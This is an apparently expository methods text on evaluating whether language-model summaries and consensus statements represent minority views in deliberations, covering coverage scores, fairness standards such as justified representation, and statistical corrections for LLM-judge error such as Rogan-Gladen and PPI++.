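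The method has other limits for value discussions. The analyst has to name the fact in advance, so the method can't replace the list of claims. The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. An audit found construction faults in 12 of the 80 pairs, but excluding them hardly changed the results. On one model, the method worked better for quantities (0.89) than for the reasons behind decisions (0.72), and an opponent most needs the summary to keep the reasons. Each of those groups had fewer than 25 pairs.

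Choosing a replacement is also difficult when the target is a reason. If Agent 8's words become "I oppose priority because older lives are worth less", the argument no longer makes sense, and that alone may change the summary's probability. A different but plausible objection, such as the difficulty of establishing a patient's age, would be better. The analyst would then have to replace the original reason everywhere it occurs, because the model could otherwise get it from another turn. For now, the method is most useful as a second check on claims the checklist marks as absent.

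### How coverage scores compare with human key points

An analyst with thousands of summaries may want a single automatic score for each. Ri and colleagues tested several such scores on summaries of what one political side argues about a topic. Five annotators highlighted the key points in 50 source texts, and a language model rewrote the highlights as short statements. The researchers then built 370 summaries that contained known numbers of these points, so true coverage was the share of points included. The annotators decided what counted as a key point, but no one rated the finished summaries directly.

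They judged each score by its Spearman correlation, which measures how well it ranks summaries by coverage overall, and by its win rate, which is how often it identifies the better of two summaries of the same source. Guessing would give a win rate of 0.50.

| Coverage score | How it works | Correlation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Rates coverage from 1 to 5 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| BERTScore recall | Matches words by similarity of meaning | 0.53 | 0.82 |
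| ROUGE recall | Measures the longest shared sequence of words | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| BLEURT | Uses a model trained to rate similarity | 0.09 | 0.53 |

Ri and colleagues recommend the LLM judge and describe the older word-matching scores as weaker. That holds for correlation, but BERTScore and ROUGE more often gave the higher score to whichever of two summaries covered more. Someone choosing between two drafts for the ethics committee might therefore prefer BERTScore. The judge was a small model, Mistral 7B, so a stronger one might change how the methods rank.

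The size of the omissions probably explains why the correlation was 0.71 for the political sources while results on clinical notes were near chance. Each political source had only a handful of key points, so leaving out one or two changed coverage a great deal. The clinical judges had to spot one missing fact among dozens. A general coverage score can therefore separate a thorough summary from a thin one, but it shouldn't be relied on to detect the loss of an argument that only Agent 10 made.

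The political task also involved scoring one side at a time, which is worth copying. If the analyst scores the ventilator summary against the whole transcript, the supporters' messages will dominate the result. Scoring it against the opponents' messages alone gives at least a rough measure of how well it covers the minority's view.

### When leaving something out is a fault

Ri and colleagues also had people check summaries written by language models. With a plain prompt, summaries included an average of 1.3 of a source's key points and left out 3.1. Every summary leaves something out, so an absent claim isn't necessarily a mistake.

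*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same observation and defines omissive bias as a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. To decide what was relevant, the researchers asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect a reference to religion in answers to everyday questions on topics such as grief, marriage and honesty. They then put 150 questions to 27 models, which mentioned religion in about 8% of their answers. They had chosen those 150 from a pool of 343 because they showed the largest gap between what people expected and what models did, so the 8% figure doesn't show how common such omissions are in general.

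Readers' expectations are an imperfect guide. Many people expected a religious reference in answers to "How old is the universe?", for example, but plenty of readers would consider "about 13.8 billion years" complete. With a discussion summary, committee members also can't expect an argument that hasn't occurred to them. The claims that the summary could have included therefore have to come from the transcript, and readers' expectations can then help to decide which of them matter most.

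Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, offer a stricter test. They use "erasure" for a harmful kind of de-emphasis, and argue that anyone who alleges it has to specify six things. Applied to the ventilator summary, they might be:

| What to specify | In the ventilator case |
|---|---|
| What someone has erased | The view that age does not change a life's worth |
| Where to look for the erasure | The summary sent to the ethics committee |
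| What information the text should reflect | The transcript of the discussion |
| What harmful pattern the text may repeat | Decision-makers hear only the majority and assume that everyone agreed |
| What a better text would look like | A summary of the same length that reports the three opponents and their reason |
| How the actual text plays the view down | It replaces the objection with a remark about fairness |

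Judging whether an omission is a fault depends mostly on comparing the summary with a better one. One of Liu and colleagues' examples is a meeting summary that leaves out an employee's contribution, which counts as a fault only if we think a good summary would have included it. Critics who write the better summary have to show that there was room for the missing view. "Three agents opposed this because age does not change a life's worth" is 12 words long. A one-page summary has room for that sentence, so leaving it out is a fault. If the committee had asked for only the recommendation in a single sentence, the same omission would be legitimate, provided that the committee could consult a fuller record.

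Agent 10's worry that older people might avoid the hospital is a harder case. Only one agent raised it, and a short summary might reasonably concentrate on the reason all three opponents shared. But it concerns a practical consequence that the committee may not have considered, which is a good argument for including it. I'd mark the claim as absent and leave the question of whether it belongs in the summary to someone who knows what the committee has to decide.

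Liu and colleagues think a single text can sometimes establish erasure, but omissive bias is a pattern, so an analyst needs many summaries to show it. Swapping the starting split also helps the analyst tell whether the summariser leaves out the equal-worth argument in particular or any view that few agents hold.

The two coverage figures help to test the usual defence of an incomplete summary, which is that it had to be short. A tight word limit would explain why a summary left out a similar share of each side's claims, but not why it included seven of the majority's eight claims and only one of the minority's four.

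## How well summaries represent minority views

A single summary that covers seven of the majority's eight claims but only one of the minority's four may not be typical. To find out whether language models usually underrepresent minority views, researchers need many summaries on several topics, and readers who can judge whether a summary reflects their own view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* brings these together in a dataset called DeliberationBank.

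### DeliberationBank and its judge

Americans wrote 3,000 opinions, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (its representativeness), how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four points.

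Having people write their opinions before they read the summary makes it harder for the summary to influence what they think their view was. But the summarising models never saw these 4,500 opinions, so a low rating could mean either that the summary left out a view or that none of the opinions being summarised had expressed it. The researchers used the ratings mainly to train and test an automatic judge, which then scored summaries against opinions that the summariser did receive.

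DeliberationJudge was trained because existing models did badly at matching human ratings of summaries. Off-the-shelf models that received the same opinions and summaries never reached a correlation above 0.4 with those ratings, though five worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-5 to 0.42 on representativeness. DeliberationJudge is a small encoder fine-tuned on 3,600 of the human annotations, and it reached a correlation of about 0.48 overall on the other 900. It takes 0.03 seconds per opinion, compared with more than eight seconds for most LLM judges, so scoring one summary against 1,000 opinions takes half a minute instead of over two hours.

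The researchers then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 opinions at a time. DeliberationJudge's scores run from 0 to 1, but the researchers stretched the scale to fit the comparisons, so ratings of 1 to 5 occupy only the middle half and one rating point equals 0.125. Averaged over the four qualities, the best model, GPT-5 mini, scored 0.622 (a rating of about 4.0) and the worst, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.550 (about 3.4).

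### Two definitions of a minority

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways.

The first method was to ask participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Those who answered "yes" formed the minority, and those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure" formed the comparison group.

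The second used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent texts, to find unusual opinions. A measure called the local outlier factor compares how densely other opinions surround a given one with how densely they surround its 20 nearest neighbours:

local outlier factor = average density around the neighbours ÷ density around the opinion

An opinion scores 2 if the area around it is half as dense as the areas around its neighbours. For the tariff question, the researchers calculated these scores separately for people with positive, negative and neutral views. For the AI question, they first sorted the responses into eight topics. They counted the highest-scoring tenth of each group as the minority.

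Under both definitions, summaries represented minority opinions less well. The table gives the gap in average representativeness, with its equivalent in rating points:

| How the researchers identified the minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | Up to 0.08 (0.64 points) | About 0.02 (0.16 points) |
| Unusual embeddings | 0.03 (0.24 points) | 0.04 (0.32 points) |

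Randomly chosen groups of the same size as the embedding-based minority differed from everyone else by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers extended the embedding method to all ten questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and was similar for every model.

The two methods mostly picked different people. On tariffs, the Jaccard similarity of the two groups (the number of people in both divided by the number in either) was 0.09. One person who reported being in the minority wrote only that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and that more data was needed, which is a common view. Another person, whose response had an unusual embedding, welcomed tariffs because they restart conversations about race, but didn't feel part of a minority.

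Neither definition matches the minority position in the ventilator discussion. The three opponents might not know that they are outnumbered. Because the embedding method looks for unusual opinions within each side, three opponents who give the same reason would look typical of their side. The method would be more likely to pick out Agent 10, who alone worries that older people may avoid the hospital. For tariffs, the researchers had recorded which side people took, so they could also have compared the smaller side with the larger one. That comparison would be more useful than either published one for judging how well summaries represent a minority like the three opponents.

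### How far to trust the gap

All of these gaps come from DeliberationJudge's scores, so they depend on its errors. Its correlation with human ratings of representativeness was about 0.5, so it accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in those ratings. The random groups show that the judge scores arbitrary sets of people alike, but they can't show that it scores tentative or unusual opinions fairly. It may give "I'm not sure, more data is needed" a low score whatever the summary contains, because a vague opinion is hard to match to any sentence.

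The error could also make a real gap look smaller, because a model trained to predict ratings tends to stay near the average when it is unsure. A bias in the one judge that scored every summary would also produce a similar gap across summarising models, which the researchers take as a sign that the problem is universal.

A more direct test is possible with the existing data. The 4,500 raters wrote their own opinions, so the researchers could identify raters with unusual opinions and compare their ratings with everyone else's. This test would not depend on the judge, although some low ratings would come from people whose view was missing from the batch.

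It is also unclear how good a correlation of 0.48 is. Each pairing of an opinion and a summary had one rater, the person who held the opinion, because nobody else can say whether a summary reflects that person's perspective. But the researchers could have asked some people to rate the same summary again. If repeated ratings correlated at 0.3, even a perfect judge's correlation with the ratings could reach only about 0.55 (the square root of 0.3), and 0.48 would be close to the limit. If they correlated at 0.8, the limit would be 0.89 and the judge would be mediocre.

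The judge also did worse on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work. Its correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20, so a hospital couldn't simply apply it to summaries about ventilators. Its ability to rank summarising models is uncertain. For the five models whose summaries people rated, its ranking on representativeness correlated with the human ranking at 0.60, but a random ordering of five models would do at least that well about 18% of the time.

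The paper is inconsistent about whether the order of the opinions matters. It lists "order bias" among its contributions, but its analysis of two models summarising 500 and 1,000 comments found no consistent advantage for early or late ones. The analysis is better evidence than the list. The prompt asked for "an overall summary" and didn't mention minority views, so the gaps show what models do by default, not what they could do with better instructions.

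Altogether, the study gives reasonable evidence that default summaries serve less common opinions somewhat worse. The size of the disadvantage is much less certain.

### Weighing the minority in a consensus statement

An ordinary summary reports what people said, whereas a consensus statement should be something the whole group can endorse. The easy way to win endorsement is to please the majority. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) checked whether their AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, did this.

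In one AI mediation system, members of a small group, typically five people, each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects the best. The members rank a few drafts and criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions for another vote. Participants preferred the system's first statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but ratings by 155 outside raters showed no significant difference in how well the two kinds of statement included the minority view.

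For a more precise answer, the researchers used a regression on embeddings. It looks for the mixture of members' opinions that comes closest to the winning statement:

statement ≈ w₁ × opinion₁ + w₂ × opinion₂ + … + wₙ × opinionₙ

Each opinion is a list of numbers, and its weight w measures how much it contributes to the mixture. The researchers split members into a majority and a minority by whether they initially agreed or disagreed with a position, then compared the weights. In a simplified version of the ventilator case, all supporters' opinions might be (1, 0) and all opponents' (0, 1). A group statement at (0.7, 0.3) would then give the opponents a total weight of 0.3, equal to their share of the group.

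Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements gave the minority weight in proportion to its size, and that the statements written after the critiques gave it more. This may be because people who dislike the first draft probably have the most to say about it. Support for the majority position grew over the deliberation even though the later statements gave the minority this extra weight.

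The 2026 paper calls the embedding measure "imperfect" because common ground is often a new idea rather than a mixture of the participants' opinions. Embeddings also reflect a text's topic better than its stance. The sentence "The group considered the view that every life has equal worth, and rejected it" would probably lie close to the opponents' opinions and so raise their weight. The regression can show that a statement covers the opponents' subject matter, but someone has to read the statement to find out whether it supports their view.

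In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the result holds only on average. For example, ten groups might each have a minority of 30%. If five of their statements give the minority a weight of 0.6 and the other five give it none, the average weight is 0.3, which matches the minority's share, but half of the minorities are not represented at all. Chooi and colleagues add that the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, readily overrides a minority in favor of even a slight majority.

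They propose a guarantee that applies to every group, the proportional veto core. A coalition can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it:

share of statements they all prefer > 1 − (coalition size ÷ group size)

The three ventilator opponents make up 30% of the group, so they can block a statement if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set contains more than 70% of the candidates. With ten candidates, they would need to agree on at least eight. A lone opponent would need to prefer more than 90%, which is impossible because only nine other statements exist. The core is the set of statements that no coalition can block, and it always contains at least one.

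A language model can produce an almost unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues also give a method that works from a random sample and tolerates a small error. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many sampled statements. They used ChatGPT to simulate the preferences of voters with different personas, and found that the Schulze method could choose statements far outside the core. Statements that a language model wrote to find common ground usually did well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population.

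The veto protects a minority from the statements it likes least, but it does not ensure that the minority's view appears. The opponents may have no strong objection to "any policy should be applied sensitively" and so let it through. They can also choose only from the statements the model drafts, so if none of these includes their reason, the chosen statement will leave it out.

### When the minority is right

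When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often a group discards a correct minority view. Zhu, Gu and colleagues did this in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) for systems in which several AI agents play medical specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. They tested six such systems on six datasets of medical questions and images, 14,400 cases in all, and had another language model audit each step for ten kinds of failure.

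One kind is the suppression of a correct minority, which the auditor records only if a minority agent gives the right answer and the step that combines the agents' views then keeps the majority's wrong one. In one case, an agent playing a radiologist noticed that the ventricles in a brain scan were enlarged, but the final answer followed two other agents that had read them as normal.

The systems suppressed a correct minority in 5.11% of all cases. The total includes cases where everyone agreed or where the minority was wrong, so the share of correct minorities that were suppressed is higher. If a correct minority appeared in 10% of cases, for example, the systems would have suppressed it in about half of those.

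The suppression rate was about 4% when the systems first combined the agents' views and 17% to 19% in the second and third rounds. More discussion may make suppression more likely, but cases that reach a third round probably also have the most persistent disagreement. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to run the same cases for a fixed number of rounds.

Measured against medical experts, the auditor had an average sensitivity of 0.965 and specificity of 0.808, but that sensitivity can't be assumed to hold for all 14,400 cases. For each kind of failure, the experts checked 20 cases that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it hadn't. In the full audit, cases without a flag for suppression outnumber flagged ones by about 19 to 1, so even a low rate of misses among them could add up to many suppressed minority views.

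Agents' roles, as well as head counts, can cause a minority view or even a majority view to be overridden. In 28.76% of cases, the combining step relied on an agent's role instead of checking the evidence. In one case, two specialists kept the same answer after looking at a scan again, but the system adopted the answer of the agent labelled "Radiology". An experimenter who gives the ventilator agents titles such as "ethicist" or "intensive care doctor" should therefore rotate the titles between the two sides.

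The audit only partly applies to value questions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) points out that agreement is evidence of correctness in tasks with verifiable answers, but deliberation has no answer key. Nobody can mark the three opponents of priority as right, so "suppression of a correct minority" has no direct equivalent. An analyst can still record that the summary left out a position that appeared in the discussion. The medical rule also doesn't distinguish between explicitly rejecting a minority view and silently omitting it, since both keep the majority's answer.

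### What a fair summary owes a minority

DeliberationBank and the Habermas Machine regression use different standards of fairness, so the same summary could pass one test and fail the other. DeliberationBank's gap is zero only if a summary reflects minority opinions as well as other opinions, however few people hold them. The regression compares the minority's weight in the summary with its share of the group. A summary that gives three opponents in a group of ten 30% of its space may meet the regression's standard but still describe their view in less detail than the supporters' view.

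Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a coverage score that can express either idea. Software groups similar opinions, finds the best match for each group in the statement, and combines the matches using weights. If the match is 0.9 for the supporters of priority and 0.4 for the opponents, equal weights give a coverage of (0.9 + 0.4) ÷ 2, or 0.65. Weights proportional to group size give 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.75. If only three people in 100 were opposed, the proportional score would rise to almost 0.89, although the opponents' match would still be 0.4. Proportional weights therefore make the score least sensitive to the smallest minorities. Under the proposal, every statement must also name unresolved conflicts, and participants can challenge how a clause represents them. The design is meant for others to test, and no trial has yet shown how well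 it works.

Justified representation, a standard from voting theory, lies between equal and proportional treatment. If a group of n people gets k items, any n/k people who share a preference should have at least one item that represents them. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, applied this standard to deliberations in which participants propose many questions for a panel of experts but have time for only a few. A selection fails if every member of a large enough group values the same omitted question more than any member values anything on the list.

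The measure of how close a selection comes to failing is the size of the largest group with such a complaint, divided by n/k. A result below 1 means the selection meets the standard. In 12 past panels with 48 to 293 participants, the questions chosen by human moderators failed in six. The worst result was 2.23, in a panel where 27 people were enough to deserve a question and a group of about 60 had a complaint.

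On average, GPT-4o's lists scored better than the moderators' in ten of the 12 panels, but their average score was slightly above 1 in three panels. The most representative selections of participants' own questions, found by an optimisation program, scored between 0.24 and 0.53. The best of 100 GPT-4o lists matched or beat those selections in six panels, all among the smaller ones. Participants' own words can therefore represent a group very well, and people can also recognise their questions.

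De and colleagues inferred how much each participant valued a question from how similar its embedding was to that of the participant's own question. This is reasonable for finding questions on the same subject, and the embeddings were fairly good at recognising duplicate questions in a separate dataset. Using embedding similarity to measure stance would be a mistake, because the audit could count opponents as represented by a sentence that contradicts them. Anyone who applies the audit to a summary should use coders' stance labels instead.

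Whether a group is entitled to a point in the summary also depends on how many points the summary makes. If the ventilator summary makes three, a group needs at least 10 ÷ 3 agents, which rounds up to four, so the three opponents don't qualify. If it makes four, the threshold is 10 ÷ 4, or 2.5, and the three opponents qualify.

Even then, the guarantee is weak. Suppose the four points include a lottery, which Agent 9, one of the three opponents, values more than anything else. Agent 9 is then satisfied, and the other two are too few to have a complaint as a group. The summary meets the standard even though it omits the view that age does not change a life's worth.

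A consensus statement may leave out even more. All ten agents might support "Hospitals should assess every patient individually", which omits their disagreement about priority. This is legitimate if the committee asked for common ground and knows it is reading only that, but misleading if the committee takes the statement for a summary. Zaghouani reports a deeper objection by Volpe, who argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never argued for structuring discussion to reach consensus.

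For the ventilator summary, the standards lead to quite different results:

| Standard | The three opponents | Agent 10's separate worry |
|---|---|---|
| Every position present | Their opposition and shared reason appear | It appears |
| Space in proportion to numbers | They get about 30% of the text | It has to fit into Agent 10's 10% |
| Justified representation, with four points | They get one point, unless another point already satisfies one of them | It has no guaranteed place |
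| Consensus statement | Their opposition may not appear | It may not appear |

An ethics committee deciding about ventilators needs the first standard for positions on the target, because it has to know that three of ten objected and why. Ten agents hold few enough positions to list on a page, but the 64,600 responses to the Canadian consultation on AI strategy contain too many. At that scale, justified representation would give the organisers a rule they could publish in advance. For example, if 10,000 people took part and the report made 50 main points, any view shared by 200 of them would be guaranteed a point. A view held by 150 people would not be, so the organisers would also have to publish a full list of positions for readers to find it.

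## Correcting counts for scorer error and reporting the result

LLM judges often overlook missing text, so the share of summaries a judge flags for omission can be far from the share that really omits something. Suppose a judge checks summaries of 1,000 ventilator discussions and flags 120 of them (12%) for silently omitting the opponents' view. Its sensitivity is 0.40 and its specificity is 0.95, so it catches 40% of the real omissions and wrongly flags 5% of the summaries that include the view. An analyst who knows those two rates can calculate the true share from the 12%.

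### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The flagged summaries are a mixture of real omissions and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

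In the example this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.40 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 ÷ 0.35, which is 20%. As a check, if 200 of the 1,000 summaries omit the view, the judge catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800, for a total of 120 flags.

The raw count was therefore 80 summaries too low. With these error rates, the raw count is too high when the true share is below about 8% and too low when the share is above that.

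The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags complete and incomplete summaries equally often. Dividing by a J of 0.35 nearly triples any error in the numerator. An error in the sensitivity also changes the result substantially. The same 12% would imply a true share of 28% if the sensitivity were 0.30 and about 16% if it were 0.50.

### What a small human-coded sample leaves open

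Analysts have to estimate these error rates from a calibration sample, a set of texts that both the judge and human coders have labelled. Suppose coders read 100 more summaries, drawn at random from the same kind of discussion, and find that 20 omit the opponents' view. The judge flagged 8 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80, which gives the sensitivity of 0.40 and specificity of 0.95.

But with 8 out of 20, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 22% to 61%. As it rises across that range, the corrected share falls from 41% to 12.5%. The specificity is also uncertain and could plausibly be as low as 88%, in which case false alarms alone would explain all 120 flags and the corrected share would be zero.

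Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines these uncertainties:

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b) ÷ m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

Here p is the flagged share of the n summaries, θ is the corrected share, a is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ omissions, and b is the specificity estimated from m₀ complete summaries. In the example, the 95% interval runs from 3% to 37%. Their recommended version, which adjusts for small samples, gives 1% to 35%. The first term contributes about a ninth of the variance, so having the judge score a million more summaries would hardly narrow the interval.

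The coders found 20 omissions in 100 random summaries, which gives a rate of 20% with an interval of about 12% to 28%. This is more precise than the estimate from adding a weak judge and correcting for its errors.

Lee and colleagues work out when this happens, assuming that judge labels are free and unlimited. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both to beat the human labels alone when half the summaries omit the view, and about 89% when a fifth do. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether a judge qualifies depends on the task as well as the judge.

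### When the judge flags almost nothing

If the judge had flagged only 3% of the summaries, the estimator would return (0.03 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.35, or about −6%. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 5% of the summaries even if every one is complete, so a likely explanation is that the error rates from the calibration sample don't apply to these summaries. Software usually replaces a negative result with zero, and a reader may then conclude that no summary omitted the view.

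*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an extreme case from a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The system's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When the flagged share is zero, the Rogan-Gladen numerator can't be positive, whatever the sensitivity, so the correction recovers none of the defects.

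A count of zero is informative only if the judge's sensitivity, the share of omissions it catches, is known. If the judge flags none of 100 summaries, its long-run flagging rate could still be as high as about 3%. Assuming it never raises a false alarm, at most about 7.5% of summaries omit the view if it catches 40% of omissions, but the limit rises to 60% if it catches 5%.

The case is weaker evidence about what LLM judges can notice than the title suggests, because nobody had connected the pass-or-fail check to the judge's quality scores. The check failed conversations only for crashes or for breaking a few fixed rules. The judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and none of those notes caused a failure. The scoring form was also too narrow. It had categories for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmations or shopping carts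 were recorded under "brand voice". A judge of summaries could likewise notice a missing objection but have nowhere to record it if the form covers only accuracy and style. An analyst who gets a rate near zero should read the judge's notes before believing it.

Zhang and colleagues also had two people label 80 conversations independently. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of the differences were real defects that one of them had missed. Correcting a judge's count against human labels gives the count that human labelers would have reached, which may still be too low.

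### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the coders' result as its starting point and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which summaries they happened to read. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a setting, λ, for how much to rely on the judge. For a simple share, the estimate is

coders' share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the other texts − judge's share in the sample)

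Suppose the coders found 25 omissions in their 100 summaries, and the judge flagged 15 of those 100 and 12% of the other 1,000. The sample then probably contained more omissions than usual. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 25% + 0.5 × (12% − 15%), or 23.5%. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI method and an estimate of 22%.

PPI++ sets λ from the data, according to how closely the judge's labels follow the coders'. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and its labels have little effect on the estimate. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, which would be near zero for the same judge, making the estimate very unstable.

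In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the methods mathematically and in simulations. They prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has a smaller variance still. The table applies the variance formulas to the ventilator example, in which the coders found 20 omissions among their 100 summaries and only the judge scored another 1,000 summaries.

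| Method | 95% interval if the judge's sensitivity is 0.40 | 95% interval if it is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Coders' labels only | 12% to 28% | 12% to 28% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3% to 37% | 14% to 26% |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 12% to 28% | 15% to 25% |
| PPI++ | 13% to 27% | 15% to 25% |

Rogan-Gladen does worse because it uses the coders' labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their finding that 20 of the 100 summaries omitted the view. PPI++ uses both. Even with PPI++, the weaker judge adds only as much information as about 20 extra human labels here, while the better one adds as much as nearly 160.

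Chen and colleagues found a much wider gap on Chatbot Arena votes, where they treated a tenth of 414 to 494 comparisons as the human-labelled sample. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges don't seem to have made the estimate more precise.

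Rogan-Gladen makes weaker assumptions than PPI++. It requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the calibration sample and the new texts, whereas PPI++ requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the same population, with the same rate of omission. If the analyst reuses an older calibration set in which half the summaries omitted the view, coders would find 50% there and the judge would flag 22.5%. PPI would add that 27.5-point difference to the 12% the judge flags in the new texts and estimate 39.5%, when the true share is 20%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 20%. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, only Rogan-Gladen stays unbiased when the two sets have different true rates.

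An analyst who can have coders label a fresh random sample should therefore use PPI++. It also works directly on average scores, such as the average softening of a position, whereas Rogan-Gladen needs separate categories. Rogan-Gladen is the better choice when the only labelled set is old or deliberately unbalanced, if there is good reason to think the judge makes the same errors on the new texts.

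### One calibration sample for several summarisers

That condition often fails when the texts come from different models. One summariser may simply leave out the opponents' view, while another replaces it with "all participants valued fairness", which a judge is more likely to mistake for coverage. Suppose the judge's sensitivity to omissions is 0.40 for summariser B but 0.30 for summariser A, and the analyst calibrates it only on B. B omits the view in 20% of summaries and A in 24%. The judge flags 12% of B's summaries and 11% of A's. Applying B's error rates to both gives the correct 20% for B but 17% for A, so the worse summariser looks better.

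Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of this error:

bias for A = [true share for A × (sensitivity for A − sensitivity for B) − (1 − true share for A) × (specificity for A − specificity for B)] ÷ J for B

Here the bias is 0.24 × (−0.10) ÷ 0.35, or about −7 percentage points. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ with a shared sample doesn't avoid the problem, because the only λ that removes the bias under stable error rates turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

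In a test on biology questions, Fiedler had judges assess the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge and calibration labels from Qwen alone, Rogan-Gladen put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate Rogan-Gladen calibration for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was more accurate. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of +15 points was too high and its interval excluded the true value.

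The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, so checking it for each model would have given reason to doubt a shared calibration. But a shared calibration can mislead even when this check finds no clear difference. On mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been zero, yet the shared calibration produced a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

### Errors that differ between the two sides

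The same problem can distort a comparison of how well summaries treat the majority and the minority. In the table, a judge checks whether summaries omit each side's main reason. The first two rows describe one imaginary study and the last two another.

| Position | True omission rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, study 1 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10.5% |
| Minority, study 1 | 30% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 12.5% |
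| Majority, study 2 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 10.5% |
| Minority, study 2 | 10% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 24% |

In study 1, the judge counts vague remarks as coverage of the minority's reason, so it measures a true gap of 20 points as only two. In study 2, the summaries cover both sides equally well, but the judge often misses the minority's reason when a summary paraphrases it, so it measures a gap of 13.5 points when the true gap is zero.

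Correcting both sides with one pooled set of error rates doesn't solve this. If study 1 has the same number of texts for each side, the pooled sensitivity is 0.375, and the corrected rates are about 17% for the majority and 23% for the minority. Their average is the correct 20%, so the correction looks successful, but the gap between them is six points instead of 20.

Hedged and plain texts need separate error rates because a judge may classify "three agents opposed this" accurately but make more errors on "some participants had reservations". If summaries hedge minority positions more often, a judge that is less accurate on hedged wording will also be less accurate on minority positions, even if it treats both sides alike when the wording is equally plain. The analyst therefore needs error rates for all four combinations of side (majority or minority) and wording (hedged or plain).

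Splitting a small calibration sample into four groups can leave too few omissions to estimate each group's sensitivity. If 100 labelled summaries contain 20 omissions, each group has only about five. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this situation that estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping each error rate within a range that the human labels make plausible. For 8 catches out of 20, the range for sensitivity would be roughly 0.29 to 0.53. A version with separate ranges for each group reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were few. This reduction comes with some bias, and the paper's groups were based on the judge's confidence, so the method is untested on hedged wording or minority positions.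 When a study is mainly about the gap, collecting more human labels is safer.

### Drawing the sample

The analyst should divide the texts into these groups before sampling and have coders label a random sample from each, with extra texts from the rare groups. To estimate an overall rate, the analyst must then weight each label by the number of texts it represents.

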